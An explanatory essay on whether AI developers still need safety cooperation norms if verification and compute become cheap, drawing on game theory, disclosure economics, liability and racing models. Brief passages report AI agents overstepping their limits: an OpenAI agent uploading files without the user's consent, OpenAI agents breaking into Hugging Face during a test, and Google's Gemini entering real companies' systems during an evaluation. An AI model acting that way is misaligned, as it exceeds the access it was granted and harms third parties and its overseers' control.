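# Whether AI developers still need cooperation norms if verification and compute become cheap

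## Three cooperation norms and what cheap verification and compute would change

Cooperation norms are shared expectations about how the companies that build the most capable AI models should behave towards one another on safety. A company follows these norms because others do (reciprocity) and because breaking them would damage trust in it (reputation). The main companies concerned are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, yet an accident at one could harm the others and a great many other people.

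The subject drew wide attention in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), recounts what followed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed a public letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had by then been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

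Two changes could alter the need for such cooperation. Verification, meaning developers' checks on one another, might become cheap. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run AI models, might become abundant. Some people expect the norms to become unnecessary then, some expect them to stay necessary, and others expect them to turn into agreements checked by inspectors. Much of the disagreement depends on what "cheap" and "abundant" mean and on what tempts a developer to stop cooperating.

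### The three norms

Shared evaluation means that developers test each other's models, or use common tests and publish the results. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

Under the norm of information sharing, developers tell one another and the public about the risks they find and the incidents they cause. For example, OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour in its own models, including one in which an AI agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*).

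Coordinated release covers when developers release powerful models, to whom, and under what safeguards. It also covers pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's September 2026 call is the clearest example.

All three norms are still weak in practice. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reports that much safety testing remains inside the companies. An analyst quoted by CBS News described OpenAI's process for disclosing incidents as "internal and voluntary".

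### How a norm differs from a contract and from a law

Norms are informal rules. Some are written into law, but a norm can influence behaviour without being codified (Setman and Kelly 2020). On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Social Norms*, people follow a norm when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. For example, a developer might be willing to publish its safety test results if its rivals publish theirs. If it stops expecting them to, it stops publishing, even though its opinion of safety testing has not changed.

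A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and a court can enforce its terms. Norms and contracts can differ, as they do for embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their editorial independence days later. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters then saw a contract whose terms can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Both companies dispute seeking broad control. Anthropic said that past evaluators decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential material and does not seek approval of the full text. Whatever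 the final terms, an evaluator in a dispute will have to rely on the contract, and the public statements will matter only as far as the company cares about its reputation.

A law binds everyone within its scope, including those who never agreed to it, and the state punishes violations. But a serious incident can fall outside a law's requirements. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research institute GovAI, notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary. They produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open, which is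 roughly what one would expect from a norm without a law behind it.

### Two developers and two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between Careful and Fast. Careful means running the full set of safety tests and holding a model back until the safeguards are ready. Fast means skipping some of that to get ahead. The numbers below give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B. They are invented only to show the structure.

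| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is Fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is Careful, A gets 3 by being Careful and 4 by going Fast. If B is Fast, A gets 1 by being Careful and 2 by going Fast. A therefore does better by going Fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go Fast and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle in 1950 during RAND's research on game theory, and Albert Tucker named it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

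It is also a collective action problem. Everyone in the group would be better off if all cooperated than if none did, but each believes it is in its own interest not to cooperate. Two developers can sincerely want a safer industry and still end up in the bottom right corner, where neither cooperates.

Now lower the reward of a lone Fast developer from 4 to 2.5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
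|---|---|---|
| A is Careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A is Fast | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival is Careful, a developer now gets 3 from being Careful and 2.5 from being Fast. If its rival is Fast, the developer still does better by being Fast, getting 2 rather than 1. Game theorists call this an assurance game (or a stag hunt) because each developer prefers to be Careful if it is sure the other will be too. The game has two stable outcomes, both Careful and both Fast, in which neither developer gains by switching on its own.

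Let p be the probability that A assigns to B being Careful. Care is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. In the assurance game, speed is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Care is worth more when p is above two thirds, a threshold that follows from the general formula in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. A developer that gives its rival a 50% chance of being Careful will therefore still go Fast. In the prisoner's dilemma, speed is worth 2 + 2p, which is always 1 more than care, so A will go Fast however much it trusts B.

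Verification therefore matters differently in the two games. In the assurance game, knowing what the rival does can be enough to keep a developer Careful. If A can see that B is Careful, p rises to 1 and A has no reason to go Fast, though if A sees that B is Fast, both end up Fast. In the prisoner's dilemma, A gains by going Fast even when it can see that B is Careful, so detection must have consequences. If a lone Fast developer can expect to lose 1.5 when others find out, through a fine, lost customers or the rival's retaliation in later rounds, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the assurance game.

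The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make the same distinction between verification, which gives information about whether others comply, and enforcement, which changes what a defector stands to gain. They write about states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, but their payoff tables also apply to AI developers. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They first lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because being first may not bring lasting dominance, so racing is no longer strictly better against a restrained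 rival. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

The last step is the hardest to accept because it counts the benefits of successful cooperation before anyone has secured it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that only the order of the payoffs deserves weight. Still, the exercise shows that people who disagree about whether developers need enforcement may disagree only about how much a developer gains by racing alone.

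Fudenberg and Koh let that quantity depend on danger. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits, and this becomes more likely as the gap widens. Racing is the only equilibrium (an outcome where neither firm gains by changing course alone) when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. Firms that see little danger therefore play a different game from firms that see a lot, even if their products, rivals and inspectors are the same.

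### Two things that verification could check

Verifying a system means checking what a model can do and whether it behaves safely, while verifying conduct means checking whether a developer does what it promised, for example on training, safety spending or release. Either can succeed where the other fails. A developer may honestly run every test it agreed to on a model whose dangerous behaviour the tests do not catch. Another may release a safe model two months earlier than it promised.

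Systems are hard to check because a good answer to one question proves little. Kumari explains that a model may respond properly at first, then give harmful information after a user has gradually changed the context. Anthropic's researchers have argued that single-prompt tests can miss how models behave in real use. A company's conduct is hard to check because the company holds the evidence and may not want to share it. OpenAI's six incident reports came out of its own training and evaluation, and readers outside the company can't easily tell whether there were other incidents.

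In the assurance game, A needs to know whether B is being Careful, and checks on conduct address that question. Checks on systems mainly change the payoffs instead. If customers could reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one, some would refuse the unsafe one, and the lone Fast developer's payoff of 4 would shrink.

Verification should count as cheap only if it carries little risk of exposing trade secrets, as well as requiring little spending on inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI fear that embedded evaluators could carry such secrets to rivals. The Indian Express reported that the safeguards under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. A developer will resist a check that exposes a training method, even if the check takes only an afternoon.

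### Two meanings of abundant compute

Abundant compute could mean that each unit has a low price, so a given training run or set of safety tests costs little. It could also mean that developers have so much compute that none of them would want more even if it were free. Tap water in a rainy city is abundant in both senses for most households.

Compute can be cheap without any developer having enough of it. If the price of chips halves, a developer and its rival can each buy twice as many on the same budget. Neither gains an advantage, and both still want more. This problem is greatest in a contest, meaning competition where the reward depends on being ahead of rivals and not on how capable one's own model is. In a contest, more compute is worth having as long as it might put a developer ahead.

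Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the point. Development in it has no direct cost, as if compute were free, yet both firms still race at full speed when the risk of disaster is low. If the two firms' capability levels are A and B, the first earns exp(αA − βB) at each moment, where α > β > 0, so each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. However, the model caps how fast a firm can go, so it doesn't show what would happen if more compute raised that cap.

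A low price also affects both rows of the payoff table. It makes thorough testing cheaper, which favours Careful, and the next training run cheaper, which favours Fast. Real satiation would remove the advantage of getting scarce hardware before one's competitors, which a price cut might not do.

### Defecting and free-riding

Developers can undermine cooperation by defecting or by free-riding. A developer defects when it breaks a norm or agreement for private gain while others keep to it. For example, a company might join a pacing agreement and secretly train a larger model than the agreement allows. A developer free-rides when it benefits from others' safety work or restraint without contributing. A company that uses a shared set of safety tests but never helps to fund or write them is free-riding, though it may not have broken any promise.

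Free-riding and defection can overlap. Contributing to a shared good can mean providing resources or holding back, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem*, which gives military service and limits on pollution as examples. A company that secretly keeps training during a pause is defecting, and it is also free-riding because it benefits from the lower risk its rivals' restraint creates. A company that never joined the pause and openly keeps training gets the same benefit without defecting.

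Free-riding does not require a prisoner's dilemma either. The entry gives the example of someone who avoids paying for a police force that millions of others support, but who would join a local patrol if there were no police. A developer could likewise rely on common tests written by others, but write its own if nobody else did. Group size also matters. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project fails without him, but that among a thousand people each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. Three leading developers are closer to the two neighbours' situation than thirty would be. If every developer waits for someone else to pay for the tests, they never get written, and no developer has anything to free-ride on.

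Cheap verification of conduct helps mostly against defection, because the gain from defecting often depends on secrecy. It helps less against free-riding, since a company that openly declines to pay for shared tests is hiding nothing an inspector could find. Cheap compute helps more directly with free-riding, because tests take compute to run and a lower price makes contributing less of a sacrifice. Companies would still be tempted to free-ride, because using results that another company has paid for costs even less.

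## The view that the norms become unnecessary

If anyone could cheaply check how safe an AI model is, buyers could choose the safer model and insurers could charge its developer less. Courts could tell whether a developer had taken proper precautions, and regulators could keep unsafe models off the market. Each developer would then have its own reasons to be careful, so developers would not need cooperation norms.

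Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, those reasons would have to reduce the payoff from going Fast by more than 1. Suppose buyers, insurers and courts together take 1.5 from any developer that goes Fast, whatever its rival does. Against a Careful rival, going Fast then yields 2.5 instead of 4, while being Careful still yields 3. Against a Fast rival, going Fast yields 0.5 instead of 2, while being Careful still yields 1. Being Careful is better in both cases, so what developers expect of one another no longer matters. It would still matter if outsiders penalised only a developer that went Fast alone, because that produces the assurance game.

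### Why developers might publish their results unasked

Outsiders can reward safety only if they see the evidence, and developers might show it even without a law or norm requiring them to. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers might voluntarily disclose the quality of their products. In the simplest version of their argument, a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can stay silent but can't get away with lying, because buyers can check any claim. Buyers know this, so they draw conclusions from silence.

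Suppose five developers have models with safety levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know there is one model at each level but not which developer has which, and they pay in proportion to the safety they expect. If all five developers stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3. Developers 4 and 5 can earn more by proving their models' levels, so they disclose. The average of the remaining three is 2, so buyers now assume that level for any silent developer. Developer 3, which had nothing to gain from disclosing before, now discloses too. Buyers then assume 1.5 for the last two, so developer 2 discloses. Only developer 1 is still silent, and buyers can infer that its model is at level 1.

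Economists call this unraveling. It can happen all at once rather than in rounds, because buyers who can follow the reasoning will treat silence as the worst case from the start. The developers in the example have made no promises to each other. Developer 5 publishes because it gains by publishing, and the rest follow because they lose by staying silent.

Disclosure also gives developers a reason to make their models safer. While nobody can check a model's safety, a developer that raises it from 3 to 4 still gets the price of a 3. Once the developer can prove the improvement, it gets the price of a 4, so the work is profitable if it costs less than the extra amount buyers will pay.

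How far the unraveling goes depends on the cost of verification. Suppose that proving a safety level costs the developer 0.75. Developers 3, 4 and 5 still disclose, but developer 2 stays silent, because it would keep only 1.25 after paying for the proof and gets 1.5 by not disclosing. The two least safe models therefore remain indistinguishable. At a cost of 3, no developer discloses, because even developer 5 would keep only 2 by disclosing and gets 3 by staying silent. The cost must be below 0.5 for every developer except the worst to disclose. The argument therefore depends on cheap verification, which matters most for exposing the least safe models.

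An agreement among developers could even weaken the incentive to make models safer. If the five agreed to publish only whether a model reaches level 3, buyers would assume level 4 for every model that passed, and developer 5 would lose the reward for its last point of safety. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* describes a similar case in which several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce exhaust emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

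### What cheap compute adds

One reason to share evaluations is that they are expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that a full set of safety tests costs $50 million. Five developers that share one set would pay $10 million each, saving $40 million each. If the cost falls to $500,000, sharing saves each developer only $400,000, which may not cover the lawyers and meetings needed to organise it. This example assumes that compute is the only cost of testing, but designing a good test also takes skilled people, whose time does not get cheaper when chips do.

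Cheap compute could also lower the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. For example, a developer might have a second model check every answer before the user sees it. If running that model costs almost nothing, the developer gives up little by using it and doesn't need assurance that its rivals are doing the same.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang expects the laboratories' balance to flip and thinks the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia would sell many of the chips, which is one reason to treat the forecast with care. Huang is also predicting more testing, not cheaper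 testing. If developers used ten times as much compute at a tenth of the price, they would spend as much on it as before.

### Who holds the view, and on what grounds

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, comes closest to the economists' case. In September 2026 he wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so laboratories have a "strong natural incentive" to make their models more aligned, meaning more faithful to what their users want. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's call for pacing. Zuckerberg also wrote that any laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind", according to Business Today's *'If you're not confident... don't release it'*. This can be true only if customers can tell which agents are aligned, so his argument assumes cheap verification.

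Zuckerberg's evidence is Meta's own conduct. Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, and he stressed that it had not first asked anyone else to do the same. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) adds that he sees "significant liability" as a further reason for developers to prevent harm. The Muse delay suggests that a developer can delay a product without others doing the same. But this is Meta's account of its own motives, and Muse is a consumer product whose failures would mostly harm Meta's customers, which is the kind of case where one would expect ordinary incentives to work best.

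Huang reaches the same conclusion, partly because he relies on market forces and partly because he doubts the danger. He told Klein that companies should not ship products that are not ready, and that those shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. He also supports third-party safety auditors. According to Business Today, he had said at a conference a week earlier that "the market forces are already there" and that no new laws were needed.

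Klein asked Huang about a letter with more than 1,300 signatories, which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that no one is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. In terms of the payoff table, he denies that a developer gains by going Fast alone. If he is right, there is no dilemma for a norm to solve. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had also told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero. Anyone who puts the risk at zero can do without coordination, whatever checks cost.

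According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, wrote in September 2026 that current laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI is not exempt from them. She made much the same point about exemptions in an April 2024 speech, when she listed collusion, price fixing, monopolisation and fraud among the things the law already forbids (Bloomberg, *Big Tech's Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers*, 2024). Her position therefore predates the pacing debate and doesn't depend on checking becoming cheaper.

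Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", but he also said that antitrust law already permits "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". He opposes a special exemption and the coordinated restraint it might protect, but leaves room for developers to warn each other about threats. Cheap verification would make the laws that Khan and Kanter rely on easier to enforce, because a court or regulator needs evidence that a product was unsafe, but neither of them bases their argument on it.

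Other critics argue that coordination protects incumbents. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said in September 2026 that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to the Indian Express, he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. In October, The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicted that pacing would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newer firms.

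Smaller developers say the same about themselves. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the laboratories with the most compute, capital and distribution. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) also quotes David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, who estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A freeze would preserve that gap. Shared safety standards can have a similar effect even without a freeze. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model is allowed to pass it.

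Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, shares the suspicion of coordination led by the leading developers, but he still thinks coordination is needed. He wrote that the rules for AI cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". But he also called the risks real and said that the world must confront them in a coordinated way, with solutions from the public and government (Karadeglia and Lord (2026), in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

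Four paying users of AI products made a similar complaint in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They accept that any one developer may slow down on its own. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*, they object to rivals agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

None of these people claims that verification has become cheap and the norms are therefore unnecessary. Zuckerberg assumes that customers can judge safety, Huang expects much more testing, and the others would object to a coordinated slowdown even if verification stayed expensive. Their arguments about incumbents show that coordination has drawbacks, some of which would fall on Cohere, but they don't show that AI can be safe without coordination. Cheap verification might ease their worry about incumbents, since outsiders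 could then see whether a safety threshold excludes dangerous models or only competitors.

### When buyers can't rely on the results

The disclosure argument depends on buyers noticing silence and understanding what it means. When only developers 1 and 2 are silent, attentive buyers assume 1.5, but buyers who have not followed what the other developers published may still assume 3. If more than a third of buyers assume 3, developer 2 gets more than 2 on average by saying nothing, so it stays silent. Most people who use an AI model will never read a safety evaluation. Large business customers might, and so might reviewers who turn the results into a simple rating, but someone has to do that work well enough for buyers to trust it.

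Noisy tests cause a different problem. Suppose a test of developer 2's model is equally likely to give a score of 1, 2 or 3. If the developer runs the test ten times, it has a 98% chance of getting at least one 3. It can then publish that score and withhold the rest. Cheap compute makes this worse because repeating the test costs almost nothing. Buyers can correct for this selective reporting only if they know how many tests the developer ran, so they would need to verify the developer's conduct as well as its model.

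Silence about incidents is also harder to interpret than silence about test scores. Buyers know that every model has some level of safety, but they do not know whether a developer has had an accident, so a developer with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. Even if tests were very cheap, developers would have weaker reasons to report incidents than to publish scores, and the norm of sharing incident information would be harder to replace than the norm of shared evaluation.

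### Harm to people who bought nothing

Buyers with perfect information would still pay mainly for their own safety. A safeguard might cost a developer $10 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm to customers and $20 million to everyone else. Customers would pay at most $6 million more for the safer model, so the developer would leave the safeguard out even though it would prevent $26 million of expected harm. The $20 million is a hazard externality, which is risk that a developer creates but doesn't count in its decisions because it falls on others.

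Recent accidents fit the example. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation, after accidentally gaining internet access. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges AI development 'as fast as we can'* reports Google's statement that the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. Neither customers choosing safer products nor Huang's rule against shipping unready ones could have prevented these accidents, because the developers were still testing. Huang told Klein that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", but customers have no power to do that.

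Customers also have less influence when every developer is careless. They can leave a Fast developer for a Careful one, but if both are Fast, they can only buy less or put up with it. A developer therefore loses customers mainly when it alone is Fast. This is again an assurance game, so market pressure would make a norm easier to keep but would not make it unnecessary.

### Liability, insurance and what a firm can pay

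Defenders of ordinary incentives can reply that courts will make developers pay for the harm that buyers ignore. If the developer in the example has to compensate outsiders for their $20 million in losses, the safeguard costs less at $10 million. The developer will then add it out of self-interest, without needing to know what its rivals are doing.

Insurance turns that distant risk into a yearly expense. Suppose an accident would cost $2 billion, and the chance of one in a given year is 1% at a careful developer and 5% at a careless one. The expected yearly cost is $20 million for the first and $100 million for the second. An insurer that cannot tell them apart might charge both $60 million, so the careful developer would get no discount for its care. If checks are cheap, the careful developer will invite an inspection and pay $80 million less than its careless rival. The insurer will then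 suspect any developer that refuses inspection, for the same reason that buyers suspected the silent ones. Cheap verification helps a good deal here because an insurer has the money and expertise to interpret technical results that most customers would not understand.

A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay its damages judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could cause a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. If a safeguard costing $400 million a year would prevent the disaster, it would benefit society but leave the developer worse off.

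Better verification doesn't solve this, because an insurer that knew the risk exactly would still charge only for the sum it had promised to cover, and insurers can run out of money too. A law could require developers to carry more insurance, which would raise the limit without removing it. Regulators could also require the safeguard before anything went wrong, but developers would then be following a rule about conduct rather than responding to incentives from buyers and insurers.

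How much the limit matters depends on the size of the worst accident. Amodei has warned that in as little as six months, AI agents could be capable of shutting down the internet, causing billions of dollars in damage. Clubic puts the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI at $1 trillion or more. On paper, either could pay for that damage, but a valuation is not cash and would probably collapse after such an accident. A smaller developer with a similar model could not pay. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, puts the chance of societal destruction at 10%, an estimate Huang calls unscientific and irresponsible. Liability could cover most of the accidents that developers need to worry about if Huang is right, but if Hinton is even roughly right, no court could make a developer pay for the accidents that matter most.

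## The view that the norms stay necessary

Even if customers, insurers and courts knew everything about a developer's models, competition could still push its safety spending below the level it would choose if it had no rivals. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, made this argument in 2019. They accept that sales, liability and regulation give AI developers reasons to make safe products, but they think these reasons are weaker in AI than in other industries.

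Cheap verification would remove some of the weakness. It would inform customers and help regulators, who may make rules that are too strict or too lax when they can't measure a risk. It would also help developers, who may be overconfident about their own systems and spend too little on precautions.

Some problems would remain even if verification and compute became cheap. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, have so many causes that a court would struggle to hold any one company liable. Developers can move to a country with looser rules. If AI progresses in sudden leaps, one developer could also get years ahead of the rest. That lead might be so valuable that the developer wouldn't care what customers thought of its system's safety, and a lawsuit could come too late.

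Competition adds to these problems, because a developer whose rival cuts safety work to gain speed has a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain by being first to market, yet they don't seem to race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and buyers already make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. The comparison also supports the view that the norms are unnecessary, since it suggests that ordinary incentives can be strong enough once somebody has put them in place.

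The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better than the first, because they can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules. If that is true of AI, developers have much less reason to race.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make a developer more likely to cooperate, by which they mean taking proper precautions while still competing. Each factor corresponds to a quantity in the assurance game, where a developer chooses between Careful and Fast.

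| Factor | What it means | Quantity in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The developer is more confident that its rival will be Careful | p |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are Careful | 3 |
| Low exposure | The developer loses less if it alone is Careful | 1 |
| Low advantage | The developer gains less if it alone is Fast | 2.5 |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if both are Fast | 2 |

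Any one of the last four factors can lower the two-thirds threshold for p. The threshold falls to one half if the 3 or the 1 rises by 0.5, or if the 2.5 or the 2 falls by 0.5.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that complied had little to fear from a competitor that didn't (low exposure). A company that ignores the USB standard gains little, because its connectors won't fit most devices (low advantage). After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate plants and share the results, because an accident at one plant could damage public trust in all of them (shared downside).

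Cheap verification mainly affects trust. If A can see what B is doing, A no longer has to guess p. But seeing B does not change how much A would gain by getting ahead, how much it would lose by falling behind, or how bad an accident would be. Similarly, a cheap test for lead in products would help catch manufacturers that cheat, but they lose their advantage only because the law bars them from the market.

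Verification can affect some of the other factors indirectly. Askell and colleagues expect openness to reduce exposure and advantage and to build trust, especially if developers open up in small steps, so that no developer has much to gain by cheating at any one step. A developer that discovers a breach early may also have time to respond before losing much.

### Racing for position and sharing the risk

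This view mainly holds that developers race for position and bear only part of the risk they add, however cheap verification becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers are each worth $1 trillion. One could cut its testing and release a model early. This would take $15 billion of business from the other two, but it would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that wiped out all three companies. The expected loss is $30 billion, but the developer bears only $10 billion of it, so it gains $5 billion overall by releasing early.

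The other two developers can make the same calculation. If all three release early, none takes business from the others, and each faces about 3 percentage points of extra risk, or an expected loss of $30 billion.

Free inspections would let each developer see the others release early, but they wouldn't change the gains or losses from doing so. Cheap compute wouldn't change them either, unless it made the business gained worth less than $15 billion. The developer would hold back if it had to count the whole $30 billion loss, or if an early release won it no business. The $20 billion that falls on its rivals is a hazard externality, and any harm to the public would add to it.

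Companies may race to build AGI even when they would be better off without it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals that team's safety level. Suppose there are two teams, capability varies between 0 and 2, and each team thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. The paper's formulas then give no risk of disaster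 if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if both teams know both.

Risk rises because a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. When teams are less hostile and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest. The model covers checks on what a rival can build but not on whether it keeps its promises, because the teams never make any.

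### A model of three racing developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer devotes a fixed 5% of its compute to safety research and divides the rest between customers and capability research, choosing a single split for the whole period. Its total compute doubles every six months regardless of the split.

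Using a capable system adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks. Slowing down gives developers more time to learn before they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at each level for longer. In the main version of the model, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so delay reduces risk. If safety research taught developers nothing, delay would only prolong the risk, and even developers acting together would not slow down.

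A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all of them. If they avoid one, they all keep their businesses, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses combined. A developer that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

The model's result depends on whether a developer would accept another month of delay. V is the fall in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) if every developer slows by a month. Delay has a cost, r, because everyone waits longer for their money. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, so developers acting together would accept the delay whenever V is at least 0.25%.

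A developer acting alone makes a different comparison. Each of N developers produces one Nth of the hazard, so slowing by a month on its own reduces the total by V/N. All the developers benefit from that, but the one that slowed counts only its own benefit. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

where κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, κ = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25% + 2.5%, or 2.75%. V must therefore be at least 8.25%, which is 33 times the figure for developers acting together.

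The table gives results for the race and four alternatives. Here, a common rule binds every developer to the single research share that maximises their joint profits.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
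| A common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the unlimited common rule. That rule nearly halts capability research for almost six years. It also leaves out harm to the public, because it is based only on the developers' profits.

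The unlimited common rule lowers risk by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest for the prize alone closes 63 points of that gap, or 91%. But if each developer already counts all the risk it adds, risk starts at 33%, and ending the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first because the two multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the benefit of delay needs that benefit to be three times as large before it will give up any chance of the prize. Averaging the two orders, Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. If the race starts with a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the hazard externality (the risk developers add but don't count) becomes the larger cause.

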